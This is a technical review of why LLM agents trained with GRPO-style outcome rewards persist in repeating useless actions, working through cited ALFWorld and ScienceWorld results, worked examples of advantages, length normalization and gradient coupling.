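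The agents that used GRPO as their warmup repeated invalid actions less often than agents did after imitation, but a larger share of their repeats were back-to-back. Across all ALFWorld test tasks, repeated invalid actions made up 6.78% of actions after GRPO and 10.10% after imitation. Back-to-back repeats of an invalid action were almost as common after GRPO (5.25% of actions) as after imitation (5.90%), so they accounted for about 77% of repeated errors after GRPO and 58% after imitation.

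In ScienceWorld the difference was reversed, with back-to-back repeats making up about 35% of repeated errors after GRPO and 55% after imitation. These are comparisons between training methods, not measurements before and after training, and they don't suggest that GRPO generally makes errors more persistent.

Less repetition also doesn't always mean fewer invalid actions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter ScienceWorld agent that had imitated the teacher, the final 60 steps of GRPO cut the share of repeats on familiar tasks from 87.8% to 48.6%, while the share of valid actions fell from 62.8% to 23.2%. The agent's average score still rose from 4.0 to 33.4 out of 100. ScienceWorld accepts some navigation commands that are missing from its list of valid actions, so an unknown number of the actions counted as invalid worked. Any that didn't work used up a step in the task, even if the agent tried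 each command only once.

### Returning to the same places

Trained agents can also repeat themselves on a larger scale by returning to places they have already searched. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* compares two trained agents on the same 128 ALFWorld episodes. The agent trained with GiGPO solved 89.1% of the episodes, with a location revisit rate of 31.5%. The other, trained to explore more productively, solved 95.3%, with a revisit rate of 18.9%. Of the GiGPO agent's observations, 16.7% duplicated earlier ones, compared with 8.7% for the other agent.

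*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* reports a similar difference. Across all ALFWorld evaluation episodes, agents trained with GRPO and GiGPO revisited places more often than they went to new ones. Agents whose training gave more precise credit to individual steps did the opposite. They also revisited places less often than the other agents in solved episodes, so the difference did not come only from failed episodes.

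Some of these returns are necessary. The figures also describe finished agents, and an untrained agent might have returned even more often.

Ye and colleagues compared agents before and after training, but they measured exploration rather than repetition. They placed each agent in an environment without a task, told it to gather information for up to 100 steps, and counted how many preselected locations, objects and possible interactions it discovered. Across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft, the Qwen2.5-7B agent discovered an average of 22.2% of these items before GRPO and 12.6% afterwards. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28.5% and 18.8%.

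These drops may not reflect repeated actions, because in five of the six combinations of model and environment, the trained agent stopped exploring sooner. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, stopped after an average of 11.8 steps in ALFWorld, compared with 36.8 before training. The exception was Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, which took 35.5 steps after training instead of 19.2 but discovered slightly less (32.8% instead of 35.5%). More of its steps must have failed to reach anything new on the list, which could reflect repeated actions or time spent on things not on the list.

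### Conditions that differ between the studies

The step limit affects how strongly outcome reward discourages repetition. If a task needs 12 actions and the limit is 30, the agent can try an empty drawer 18 extra times and still receive a reward of 1. GRPO discourages this repetition only to the extent that it makes failure more likely. When loops use up all the available steps, they turn possible successes into failures, so the reward discourages them much more strongly.

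A training run reported in *LiteResearcher* (2026) fits this explanation. The agent did research by writing its own search queries, and its loops became less common under outcome reward alone. Over 420 training steps, the mean reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70, the average number of turns fell from 30 to 24, and the share of runs that hit a limit before finishing fell from 28% to 2%. These numbers support the reported decline in loops but don't show how large it was, because they measure success and length rather than repetition.

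Free-form search queries also make repetition harder to recognise. In ALFWorld, the agent chooses from a closed list, so a repeated action such as opening drawer 1 has the same text each time. A search agent can change one word in a query and get the same results, and a rule that looks for identical text will miss the repeat. If training taught the agent to reword its failed searches, the number of exact repeats would fall even though the searches were no more useful.

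The quality of the cold start also varied widely. Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% of new ALFWorld tasks of familiar types after its cold start. Qiao and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 6.1% of familiar tasks after imitating the teacher, and about 60% of its actions were repeats. Imitation therefore does not reliably remove repetition before reinforcement learning starts.

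This difference may help explain the opposite trends. A model that fails most tasks has many loops that contribute to failure, which GRPO can remove. A model that succeeds more than half the time may have fewer of these loops, and a larger share of its repeats may occur in successful runs. No study has tested this by tracking both the number of repeats and their consistency as weak and strong models are trained.

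It is also unknown how much repetition varies between training runs. Liu and colleagues report no additional training seeds or error bars for their repetition curve. Qiao and colleagues repeated one comparison with a second seed, but they report only task success for it, not repetition. These two groups and Ye and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to much larger agents.

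## Whether outcome rewards reinforce repeated actions

Under GRPO, a useless repeat in a successful run gets the same positive advantage as the action that solved the task. Liu and colleagues describe this reward miscalibration as the prevailing explanation for why agents keep repeating themselves after training, but they reject it because the same repeats also occur in failed runs, where their advantage is negative. Their argument holds only for repeats that make failure more likely, and many repeats just waste a step.

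### Credit for mistakes in successful runs

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GiGPO, illustrates the problem with an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. From a page of search results, an agent opens the second item, which is wrong. It goes back to the results, opens the first item and completes the task. GRPO gives both choices the same positive advantage, although the agent made them on the same page and only one was right.

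Feng and colleagues write that methods like GRPO, applied unchanged to long tasks, collapse "step-level distinctions". They observe that agents often return to the same state because of ineffective actions or loops, so a successful run can easily contain such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say the result is agents that find solutions without learning to reason coherently. *Every Step Counts* (2026), a paper on training models to write database queries, extends the criticism to GiGPO, because GiGPO's scores for individual steps still come from the final outcome.

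The hypothesis looks even more plausible for an agent that usually succeeds. Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed, and repeats occur in 20% of the successful runs and 40% of the failed ones. Repeats then occur in 18 successful runs and 4 failed ones, so GRPO reinforces them more than four times as often as it discourages them.

However, the two kinds of update differ in size. With a mean reward of 0.9, each success has an advantage of +0.1 and each failure −0.9, before division by the standard deviation. The 18 successes with repeats contribute +1.8 and the 4 failures with repeats contribute −3.6, for a total of −1.8. Subtracting the mean makes the advantages across the whole group sum to zero, so the direction of the update depends on whether repeats occur at a higher rate among successes or failures, not on which has more repeats in total.

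### The average over successes and failures

Liu and colleagues state this result as Lemma 3.1. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes a flawed action, $p$ the probability of failure without it, and $p+r$ the probability of failure with it, so $r$ is the risk that the action adds. The mean reward is then the overall success rate, $1-p-qr$.

A run with the flawed action succeeds with probability $q(1-p-r)$ and has an advantage of $p+qr$. It fails with probability $q(p+r)$ and has an advantage of $p+qr-1$. Multiplying each advantage by its probability and adding the results gives

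$$q(1-p-r)(p+qr) + q(p+r)(p+qr-1) = q(p+qr) - q(p+r) = qr(q-1)$$

The result is negative whenever the action adds some risk and the agent does not always take it. The baseline failure rate $p$ cancels out.

Suppose the agent in the pencil task reopens drawer 1 with probability 0.4. It fails 30% of the time if it moves on and 50% if it reopens the drawer, so $r$ is 0.2. The table shows the expected results of 100 runs.

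| Action and outcome | Runs | Advantage of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on, succeeds | 42 | +0.38 |
| Moves on, fails | 18 | −0.62 |
| Reopens the drawer, succeeds | 20 | +0.38 |
| Reopens the drawer, fails | 20 | −0.62 |

Of the 100 runs, 62 succeed and 38 fail. The repeat occurs in 20 of the successes (32%) and 20 of the failures (53%). GRPO therefore reinforces it in 20 runs and discourages it in 20, but the negative updates are larger. The advantages for these 40 runs sum to −4.8. Averaged over all 100 runs, this is −0.048, which matches $0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-0.6)$. Averaged over only the 40 runs that contain the repeat, it is −0.12.

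Liu and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would change the size of the average but not its sign, as long as the attempts are independent. In a group of 8, the mean includes each run's own reward, which moves the average closer to zero, from −0.048 to −0.042.

Misplaced credit therefore occurs in individual runs, but in this model it is outweighed on average. To check whether real repeats follow the same pattern, Liu and colleagues plotted repetition in successful and failed trajectories. They report that some flawed actions appeared more often in the failures, and conclude that these actions should have a negative expected advantage. Chen and colleagues' loop data are consistent with this, since runs with loops failed more often in all six of their models.

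Both comparisons may mix different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. A difficult task can produce both more loops and more failures, so if the plotted runs came from a mixture of tasks, repeats could be more common in failures overall without being more common in the failed attempts at any one task. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they separated the tasks. Their claim also covers only some flawed actions, so others may be as common in successes as in failures.

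### Repeats that only waste a step

If $r$ is zero, the expected advantage is zero, so outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages the action on average. Reopening an empty drawer can be such a case. The drawer doesn't change, and the agent faces the same choice with one fewer step left. If it still has plenty of steps and chooses as it did before, its chance of success is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues describe repeated actions as a common mistake with small risk. At $q=0.4$, lowering the added risk from 0.2 to 0.01 reduces the expected penalty from 0.048 to 0.0024. The lemma therefore implies only weak correction for the kind of mistake it is meant to explain.

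The lemma also treats $r$ as fixed, but the risk of failure after one repeat depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a task takes 12 actions and the limit is 30 steps, so the agent has 18 steps to spare. Suppose it reopens the drawer with the same probability $q$ at every step until it leaves, and then makes no further mistakes. After the first wasted step, it fails only if it reopens the drawer another 18 times in a row, so $r=q^{18}$.

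| Probability of reopening the drawer | Risk added by the first repeat | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01% | −0.00002 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | −0.003 |
| 0.95 | 40% | −0.019 |
| 0.99 | 83% | −0.008 |

At a repeat probability of 0.6, the agent would repeat the action in at least 5 of 10 samples about 83% of the time, so Liu and colleagues' test would usually class the repeat as highly consistent. Yet outcome reward would hardly discourage it. The penalty becomes noticeable only once the agent repeats the action often enough to use up its spare steps, and it is largest at a probability of 0.95. Above that, the penalty shrinks because the agent leaves the drawer so rarely that GRPO has few such runs to compare with the rest. At 0.95, all 8 attempts in a group would reopen the drawer 66% of the time.

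In this example, outcome reward prevents the worst loops but not milder ones. If the limit were 12 steps instead of 30, a single repeat would cause failure.

The probability of a harmless repeat can still change when its expected advantage is zero. By chance, runs with the repeat may succeed more often than other runs in one batch and less often in another. The resulting updates push the probability up and down, and they tend to be smaller when it is close to 0 or 1. Some harmless repeats could therefore drift to a high probability and stay there for a long time, while others become rare. This would resemble the split that Liu and colleagues saw among bad actions, but no study has tested this explanation.

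GRPO's clipping rule may also reinforce repeated actions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al.) found that clipping made a model's outputs more deterministic when rewards carried no useful information about the answer. If the same happens with repeats that do not affect success, training could make an agent more consistent even if repeating earns no more reward on average. This would require developers to make more than one update from each fresh batch, since clipping has no effect with only one.

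### Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome

GRPO also gives no signal when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate the probability that a group of $n$ attempts contains both outcomes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, it is

$$P = 1 - s^n - (1-s)^n$$

At a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups of 8 attempts contain only successes. In such a group, one attempt might go straight to the pencil while another reopens the drawer 15 times, yet both receive an advantage of zero.

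Liu and colleagues' larger model succeeded on 92.3% of ALFWorld task variants it had seen in training. If it had that success rate on every task, 53% of groups of 8 attempts would contain only successes. The share would be higher if the tasks varied in difficulty, because nearly all groups on the easier tasks would contain only successes.

At a success rate of 5%, only 34% of groups of 8 attempts contain a success. An agent that gets stuck at the drawer in all 8 attempts receives no signal to do something else, although the loops are now causing every failure. Pu and colleagues recommend more attempts per task. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raises the share of groups with both a success and a failure from 34% to 81% at a 5% success rate, and from 57% to 97% at a 90% success rate.

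These groups produce an update of zero, so they cannot reinforce an action. They can help explain why repeated actions survive training, but not why some become more consistent.

Pu and colleagues also found evidence that long tasks do not always require step-level rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, often over dozens of turns, and rewarded it only for complete success. They used larger groups, made one update per batch and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model's score on the benchmark's standard test rose by more than 50 points to 86.9 out of 100. Because the score measures task success, the agent may still have wasted steps, but misplaced credit did not stop it from improving substantially.

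### Small groups and lucky successes

Even when outcomes differ, an action's total advantage in a single group often has the wrong sign. In the example with a 40% repeat rate and an added risk of 0.2, the repeat's total advantage in a group of 8 is positive about 26% of the time, negative about 63% of the time, and zero in the remaining 11%.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes some of these errors larger. If only one of 8 attempts succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. As Pu and colleagues point out, a single lucky success can dominate the update. If the agent reopened the drawer in that run, the update strongly reinforces the repeat even though it did not help.

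GRPO can also strongly discourage a loop. If 7 attempts succeed and one loops until the step limit, the failed run has an advantage of −2.65. Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation can give very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large gradients, and they also test a version of their method without that division.

Training averages out these errors over many groups, but a smaller added risk requires more groups. With an added risk of 0.2, about 14 groups are enough for the average penalty to be twice its standard error. With an added risk of 0.01, this would take about 5,000 groups, assuming that the agent's behaviour stays fixed and every attempt reaches the same choice.

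Liu and colleagues trained their smaller model for 200 epochs, with 16 tasks per batch and 8 attempts per task. If each epoch consisted of one batch, the run had 3,200 groups of 8 attempts. Only some of these would have involved the empty drawer, so noise could easily hide the signal against a repeat that prevents one success in a hundred. But noise alone doesn't favour repetition, because it is as likely to make a harmless action less probable as more probable.

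### Repeats that accompany success for other reasons

Lemma 3.1 assumes that the chance of making the mistake is unrelated to anything else that affects success. Repeats could break this assumption if they occurred mostly in runs that were already going well. For example, an agent might recheck a drawer only after it has found the pencil.

Suppose the agent finds the pencil early in half of its runs. It repeats itself in 40% of those runs and in 10% of the others. Without a repeat, the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it finds the pencil early and 30% of the time when it doesn't. A repeat lowers either success rate by 10 percentage points.

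Overall, 57.5% of runs succeed, compared with 68% of runs that contain a repeat. The repeat therefore has an average advantage of +0.105, even though it always makes success less likely. It occurs in 30% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones, so a plot like the one Liu and colleagues made would make it look useful.

Even so, GRPO may not make the repeat more likely. In the runs where the agent finds the pencil early, repeating has an advantage of +0.225 and moving on has +0.325. The two probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of the action with the larger advantage rises and the other falls. Repeating is also the worse choice in the remaining runs. If the model could adjust its behaviour separately in each situation, the average update would lower the probability of repeating in both.

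A neural network does not make such separate adjustments, so gradient coupling could still raise the probability of the repeat.

Scoring each step instead of the outcome doesn't automatically prevent rewards for actions that merely coincide with success. In *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Meng (2026) criticises existing step-level rewards as mostly correlational. They reward steps that look like retrieval, reflection or verification without estimating whether those steps contribute to success. A better test of a repeated action would restart the agent many times from the same point, force the repetition in half of the runs, block it in the other half, and compare success rates.

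### Long failures and length normalization

The lemma also leaves out the original GRPO method's averaging of the update over the tokens of each response, which gives each token in a long response less weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a length bias and finds the same kind of averaging in several open-source implementations of PPO.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the bias favours brevity in successes, because short ones are reinforced more strongly per token than long ones. Short failures are also penalized more strongly per token, which weakens the pressure against long wrong answers. An agent that fails after reopening a drawer until the step limit could likewise receive a weaker penalty per token.

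Suppose a group has 5 successes, each with an advantage of about 0.77, and 3 failures, each with an advantage of about −1.29. Each success takes 12 actions, including 1 repeat, and each failure takes 30 actions, including 2 repeats. All actions have the same number of tokens. Without length normalization, the repeats' advantages add up to 5 × 0.77 − 6 × 1.29, or about −3.9, so GRPO discourages repetition overall. With length normalization, each repeat has a weight of 0.77/12 in a success and −1.29/30 in a failure. The total is then about +0.06, so GRPO encourages repetition overall.

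The sign changes because, with length normalization, GRPO effectively compares the share of actions that are repeats, which is 8.3% in the successes and 6.7% in the failures. If each failed run instead contained 18 repeats, they would make up 60% of its actions, and the total would be strongly negative even after normalization. Length normalization could therefore reverse the penalty on occasional repeats, but it would only weaken the penalty on long loops.

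Some later methods change this averaging, so the problem is not inherent in outcome reward. Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that it also removes the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for moving away from a reference model. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives each token equal weight.

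Most evidence about length comes from models that write a single answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. Length normalization could contribute to that gap, but difficult problems can also lead to longer answers and more mistakes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* compared training on only successes with training on only failures and found that removing the length bias did not change the overall pattern of performance.

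Whether the bias affects an agent depends on what the training software treats as one response. Wang and colleagues' method joins all the steps of a run into a single response, so a long loop dilutes the penalty on each of its actions. Pu and colleagues identify the same problem in agent training and give every action token in the batch equal weight. They are mainly concerned with long successful runs, in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers, because averaging by length also weakens the reward for the recovery.

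Other software treats each step as a separate training sample. Length normalization then depends on how much the agent writes at that step, not on how many steps the run contains. A 30-step failure contributes 30 samples, and reopening the drawer does not dilute the penalty on earlier attempts. Liu and colleagues give the model a new prompt at each step but do not specify how they average the updates, so it is unclear whether long loops diluted the penalty in their experiments.

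### How a flawed action can rise when a worse one falls

An action with a negative expected advantage can still become more likely. Action probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of a serious mistake frees probability for other actions. A milder mistake may gain more probability this way than it loses from its own penalty.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. According to the paper, training with DPO for too long can make even the preferred answer less likely. Lowering the rejected answer's probability shifts it to other answers, and much of it can go to one that the model already favours.

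Consider an agent with three possible actions at drawer 1. Reopening the drawer is a mild flaw, taking the wrong object is a severe one, and opening drawer 3 is the good action. For a small update with step size $\eta$, the change in the logarithm of an action's probability $\pi_i$ is

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\left(g_i - \sum_j \pi_j g_j\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the action's advantage multiplied by its probability. The sum is −0.0168 in the example below, so subtracting it raises all three actions slightly.

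| Action | Probability | Failure rate | Weighted advantage $g_i$ | Change in log-probability, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen drawer 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.009 | +0.008 |
| Take the wrong object | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.195 | −0.178 |
| Open drawer 3 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.204 | +0.221 |

Reopening the drawer becomes very slightly more likely even though its advantage is negative. With a step size of 0.1, its probability rises from 0.1000 to about 0.1001, while the good action's probability rises from 0.400 to about 0.409.

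Liu and colleagues analyse this situation in Theorem 3.2. They use $q$ and $r$ for the mild flaw and $\hat q$ and $\hat r$ for the severe one, and measure both risks against the average failure rate when the agent does not take the mild action. That rate is 0.5 in this example, so $r$ is 0.1 and $\hat r$ is 0.4. Rearranged, their condition for the mild flaw to become more likely is

$$\hat q\hat r(2\hat q-1) \ge 2qr(1-q-\hat q)$$

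The left side is 0 and the right side is 0.008, so the condition wrongly predicts that the mild flaw will become less likely. The discrepancy comes from an algebraic slip in their appendix, where a term that should be $2q\hat q r$ appears as $2q\hat q\hat r$. Correcting it gives

$$\hat q\hat r(2\hat q+q-1) \ge 2qr\left[(1-q)^2-\hat q(1-q)+\hat q^2\right]$$

The left side is now 0.020 and the right side is 0.012, so the condition correctly predicts a rise. For a mild flaw with some added risk, the right side is positive, so a rise is possible only if $2\hat q+q>1$, which means the severe flaw must be more likely than the good action.

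The slip does not affect the theorem's second result, that the good action always becomes more probable relative to the mild flaw. In the example, the difference between their log-probabilities grows by 0.213 for each unit of step size. The rise in the mild flaw's probability is temporary. If the severe flaw falls to a probability of 0.4 and the good action rises to 0.5, with the mild flaw still at 0.1, the next update lowers the mild flaw's probability.

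A harmless repeat with $r=0$ follows the same pattern. Its probability rises while the severe flaw is more likely than the good action and falls once the good action is more likely. This could increase repetition early in training, especially in a weak model that makes many serious mistakes. It doesn't explain well why repeats become more consistent late in training, when good actions should usually be more likely than serious mistakes.

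The three-action example is also a simplification because a language model chooses tokens rather than whole actions, and different actions often share tokens such as "open" or "drawer". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO at the level of tokens and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes a single situation and training that changes only the model's final layer, so it does not show whether reinforcing a good action in another situation can raise the probability of reopening the drawer.

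## How updates to good actions can strengthen repeated ones

When GRPO reinforces the first look into drawer 1, it can also make the agent more likely to open the drawer again, because the two decisions come from nearly identical prompts and one change to the model's parameters affects both. Liu and colleagues call this gradient coupling and regard it as the main reason flawed actions, including repeats, persist through training. Their experiments show that an update on one ALFWorld sample changes the probabilities in others, but not that this effect causes repeated actions to become more consistent.

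### Why two situations share an update

In one prompt from the pencil task, the agent is standing in front of drawer 1, which is closed. In the next, it has opened the drawer and found it empty. The second prompt has one more action and observation, a higher step count and a slightly different list of admissible actions, but the task, the instructions and most of the history are unchanged. The same text, "open drawer 1", is the useful action in the first prompt and the useless one in the second.

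As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a hidden state at each token, a vector of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer compares the hidden state with a vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability. Reinforcing "open drawer 1" in the first prompt adjusts the last layer so that the hidden state from that prompt matches those words better. If the hidden state from the second prompt is close to the first, it will match them better too.

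The two hidden states differ because one has to represent a closed drawer and the other an empty one. That difference limits the spillover only if it makes up a large part of the vectors. When most of each vector represents the task, the room and the format of the reply, the update has almost the same effect in both situations.

This spillover is also how a network generalizes. Without it, an agent would have to learn separately how to open each drawer. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls generalization between states in reinforcement learning "interference" and notes that too much of it can make training unstable. To a first approximation, interference is gradient alignment. A sample's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of that sample's action fastest. If two samples' gradients point the same way, reinforcing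 one also reinforces the other.

### The token-level expression

Liu and colleagues take their formula for this effect from Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. That paper is about mathematics problems and the reverse effect, in which penalties on wrong answers hold back right ones. For two responses, the coupling is a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each response:

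$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k, h'_{k'}\rangle, \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = \langle e_k-\pi_k,\; e'_{k'}-\pi'_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden state just before token $k$ of the first response, and $h'_{k'}$ is its counterpart in the second. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which for vectors of a given length is largest when they point the same way. The vector $e_k$ has a 1 for the token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token, and $\pi_k$ contains the probability the model gave each token. Their difference is the prediction error.

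Suppose an agent has only two actions, opening drawer 1 and opening drawer 3, and each is a single token. In front of the closed drawer, it opens drawer 1 with probability 0.7, so the prediction error for that action is (0.3, −0.3). After finding the drawer empty, it opens drawer 1 again with probability 0.6, giving an error of (0.4, −0.4). The inner product of the errors is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the hidden states have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, the coupling is 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.22.

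A single update reinforces the first opening, with a learning rate and advantage whose product is 0.1. It raises the probability of the useful opening from 0.700 to 0.712 and that of the useless one from 0.600 to 0.613. The useless opening gains as much as the useful one, although the agent never received a reward for it. Opening drawer 3 in the second situation becomes less likely because its prediction error points the other way.

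The formula also implies that tokens the model finds harder to predict, such as the verb that begins a command or the tokens in its reasoning that determine its plan, add more to the coupling. If the model assigns almost all probability to "1" after "open drawer", the prediction error at that token is close to zero and the token adds little. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools. It concludes that a wrong response interferes most with a right one when the two are similar and the model gave the wrong one a low probability.

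Deng and colleagues derived their expression for different answers to one question, while Liu and colleagues apply it to different prompts, which the algebra allows. The inner product is symmetric, so if penalizing a flawed action makes a good one less likely, reinforcing the good one makes the flawed one more likely. The derivation treats each hidden state as a separate quantity that training can adjust freely, so different prompts share only the last layer. In a real network they share every layer, so the true coupling could be stronger or weaker than the formula gives.

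Deng and colleagues tested the formula on single updates. For each math question, they generated 8 answers, made one GRPO update starting from the original model, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. Some right answers gained little and others became less likely. In most of these cases, leaving out the penalties on wrong answers made the gain much larger. The wrong answers behind the worst cases were often nearly right, and one had the correct result in the wrong format.

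A score based on the formula partly predicted which questions' right answers would gain least. Deng and colleagues ranked 57 questions by this score for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the top ten included five of the ten questions with the smallest gains. Chance would give fewer than two. For a Qwen mathematics model of the same size, the top ten included six, compared with about two by chance. Removing the penalty from the highest-scoring tokens also helped right answers more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. These results are good evidence that coupling affects single updates in mathematics, but they don't cover agents or a whole training run.

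### Measurements in agent environments

In the most direct experiment on agents, Liu and colleagues generated ALFWorld trajectories and picked pairs of samples, where each sample was a prompt and the model's output. They took one gradient step on the first sample and measured how the probability of the second output changed. The change was noticeable, and it was largest when both samples had the same action but different prompts. An agent that reopens a drawer produces such a pair, because it repeats a command in a new situation.

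The experiment shows that coupling exists in ALFWorld, but it gives incomplete information about repeats because Liu and colleagues grouped the results by action, not by whether the action was useful in its situation. A large effect between one "open drawer 1" and another could therefore come from two sensible first openings in different runs, in which case the coupling is helpful.

In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues measured the similarity between the gradients of good and bad samples. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction.

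| Environment | Similarity between good and bad samples |
|---|---|
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| ALFWorld | 0.87 to 0.90 |

These values did not decline during GRPO, so training on outcomes evidently did not teach the model to represent good and bad actions in a way that kept updates to one from affecting the other. The comparison appears to pair task types from training with other types, and two successive prompts from one run are probably more alike than those pairs.

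An example from the revised paper shows where the similarity comes from. An agent standing in front of a closed fridge has to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. In the good response, the agent reasons that the fridge may contain an egg and opens the fridge. In the bad response, it reasons in much the same words but then examines the fridge from outside. Most of the text in each response would also be appropriate in the other.

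These similarities are between average gradients, however, and averaging makes gradients look more alike because it cancels what is specific to each sample. If any two individual gradients, good or bad, have a similarity of 0.2, the average of 30 good gradients and the average of 30 bad ones will have a similarity of 0.88. A value near 0.9 is therefore compatible with fairly weak coupling between an individual first opening and an individual repeat. Averaging doesn't account for the contrast with mathematics, though, because with the same number of samples, a similarity of 0.18 between averages would correspond to a similarity below 0.01 between individual gradients.

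A separate measurement in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) partly supports this account. The paper compared gradients across 16 runs of a tool-using agent. Gradients from reasoning tokens pointed in similar directions across runs, and so did gradients from tool-use tokens. But within a run, the two kinds of gradient were nearly perpendicular, so an update to one kind of token should have little direct effect on the other. If the same holds in ALFWorld, most of the change in a repeated command's probability would come from updates to other commands, and reinforcing a plan would affect the command mainly by changing what the agent writes before it. The paper did not measure good and bad samples separately.

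### A constant push against a changing correction

Whether coupling makes a flawed action more likely depends on how it compares with the action's own penalty. Liu and colleagues represent the combined effect of all the good samples as a constant positive advantage $c$ on the flawed action. The action's own expected advantage is $-qr(1-q)$, as in Lemma 3.1, where $q$ is its probability and $r$ the risk of failure that it adds. The flawed action becomes more likely when

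$$c > qr(1-q)$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.06. The correction on the right-hand side is largest at a probability of 0.5 and shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

| Probability of the flawed action | Correction | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.036 | Rises |
| 0.18 | 0.06 | Balanced |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | Falls |
| 0.60 | 0.096 | Falls |
| 0.82 | 0.06 | Balanced |
| 0.90 | 0.036 | Rises |

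The balance at 0.18 is stable. If the probability is a little lower, the outside push raises it, and if it is a little higher, the correction lowers it. The balance at 0.82 is unstable. An action with probability 0.81 falls to 0.18, while one with probability 0.83 rises towards certainty. If the push is greater than 0.1, the correction's largest value, there is no balance and the action becomes more likely from any starting point.

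Liu and colleagues call the range of $q$ below 0.5 the "Safe Regime", because a rise in $q$ there strengthens the correction, and the range above 0.5 the "Danger Zone", because a rise in $q$ there weakens it. But at 0.6 the correction is still 0.096, well above the push of 0.06, so the action becomes less likely. The dangerous range in this example starts at 0.82. The range below 0.5 isn't always safe either, since a push above 0.1 would overcome the correction there too. Even the push of 0.06 keeps $q$ at 0.18 instead of letting the action disappear.

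In this model, the most worrying repeats are those that do little harm. If $r$ is 0.01, the correction never exceeds 0.0025, so a push of 0.003 would make the repeat more likely whatever its probability. If the repeat is harmless, there is no correction, and any positive push makes it more likely. Coupling could therefore explain why training favors the repeat, which reward miscalibration does not.

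Treating $c$ as constant is only partly justified. In the two-action example, the push on the repeat does not depend on the repeat's own probability $p$ if we measure the change in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. But it does depend on how often the agent chooses the good action. As the agent gets closer to choosing an action every time, GRPO reinforces it less, because fewer runs without that action remain for comparison. If the push in the table falls from 0.06 to 0.03, the unstable balance moves from 0.82 to 0.92, and an action at 0.90 starts to fall instead of rising.

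The constant also obscures updates that make repetition less likely. If the agent wastes its last steps reopening drawer 2 and GRPO penalizes the repeat, the same mechanism should make the agent less likely to reopen drawer 1. Reinforcing the decision to leave an empty cabinet should have the same effect. Liu and colleagues accept that coupling speeds up learning when both samples are good or both are bad.

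Whether $c$ is positive therefore depends on which situations the model represents as similar. If its hidden states mainly reflect which objects and commands are present, reinforcing first openings will also strengthen repeats. If they clearly represent that the agent has already tried something, penalties on one repeat will weaken the others. The one-step experiment suggests that shared words matter a good deal, but it does not show the net effect.

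### Two actions that change together

Liu and colleagues also drop the constant and let a good action and a flawed one influence each other. Let $A_1$ be the expected advantage of the good action, $A_2$ that of the flawed one, and $\delta$ the fraction of each that spills over to the other. The effective advantages are

$$A_1+\delta A_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2+\delta A_1$$

The reasoning of Lemma 3.1 gives an expected advantage of $bp(1-p)$ for a good action that has probability $p$ and lowers the risk of failure by $b$. Suppose the flawed action has a probability of 0.6 and adds a risk of 0.1, the good action lowers the risk by 0.3, and the coupling is 0.5. The flawed action's own correction is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024. The table compares this with the push from the good action.

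| Probability of the good action | Push on the flawed action | Net effect on the flawed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0135 | −0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.0375 | +0.0135 |
| 0.7 | 0.0315 | +0.0075 |
| 0.8 | 0.0240 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0135 | −0.0105 |

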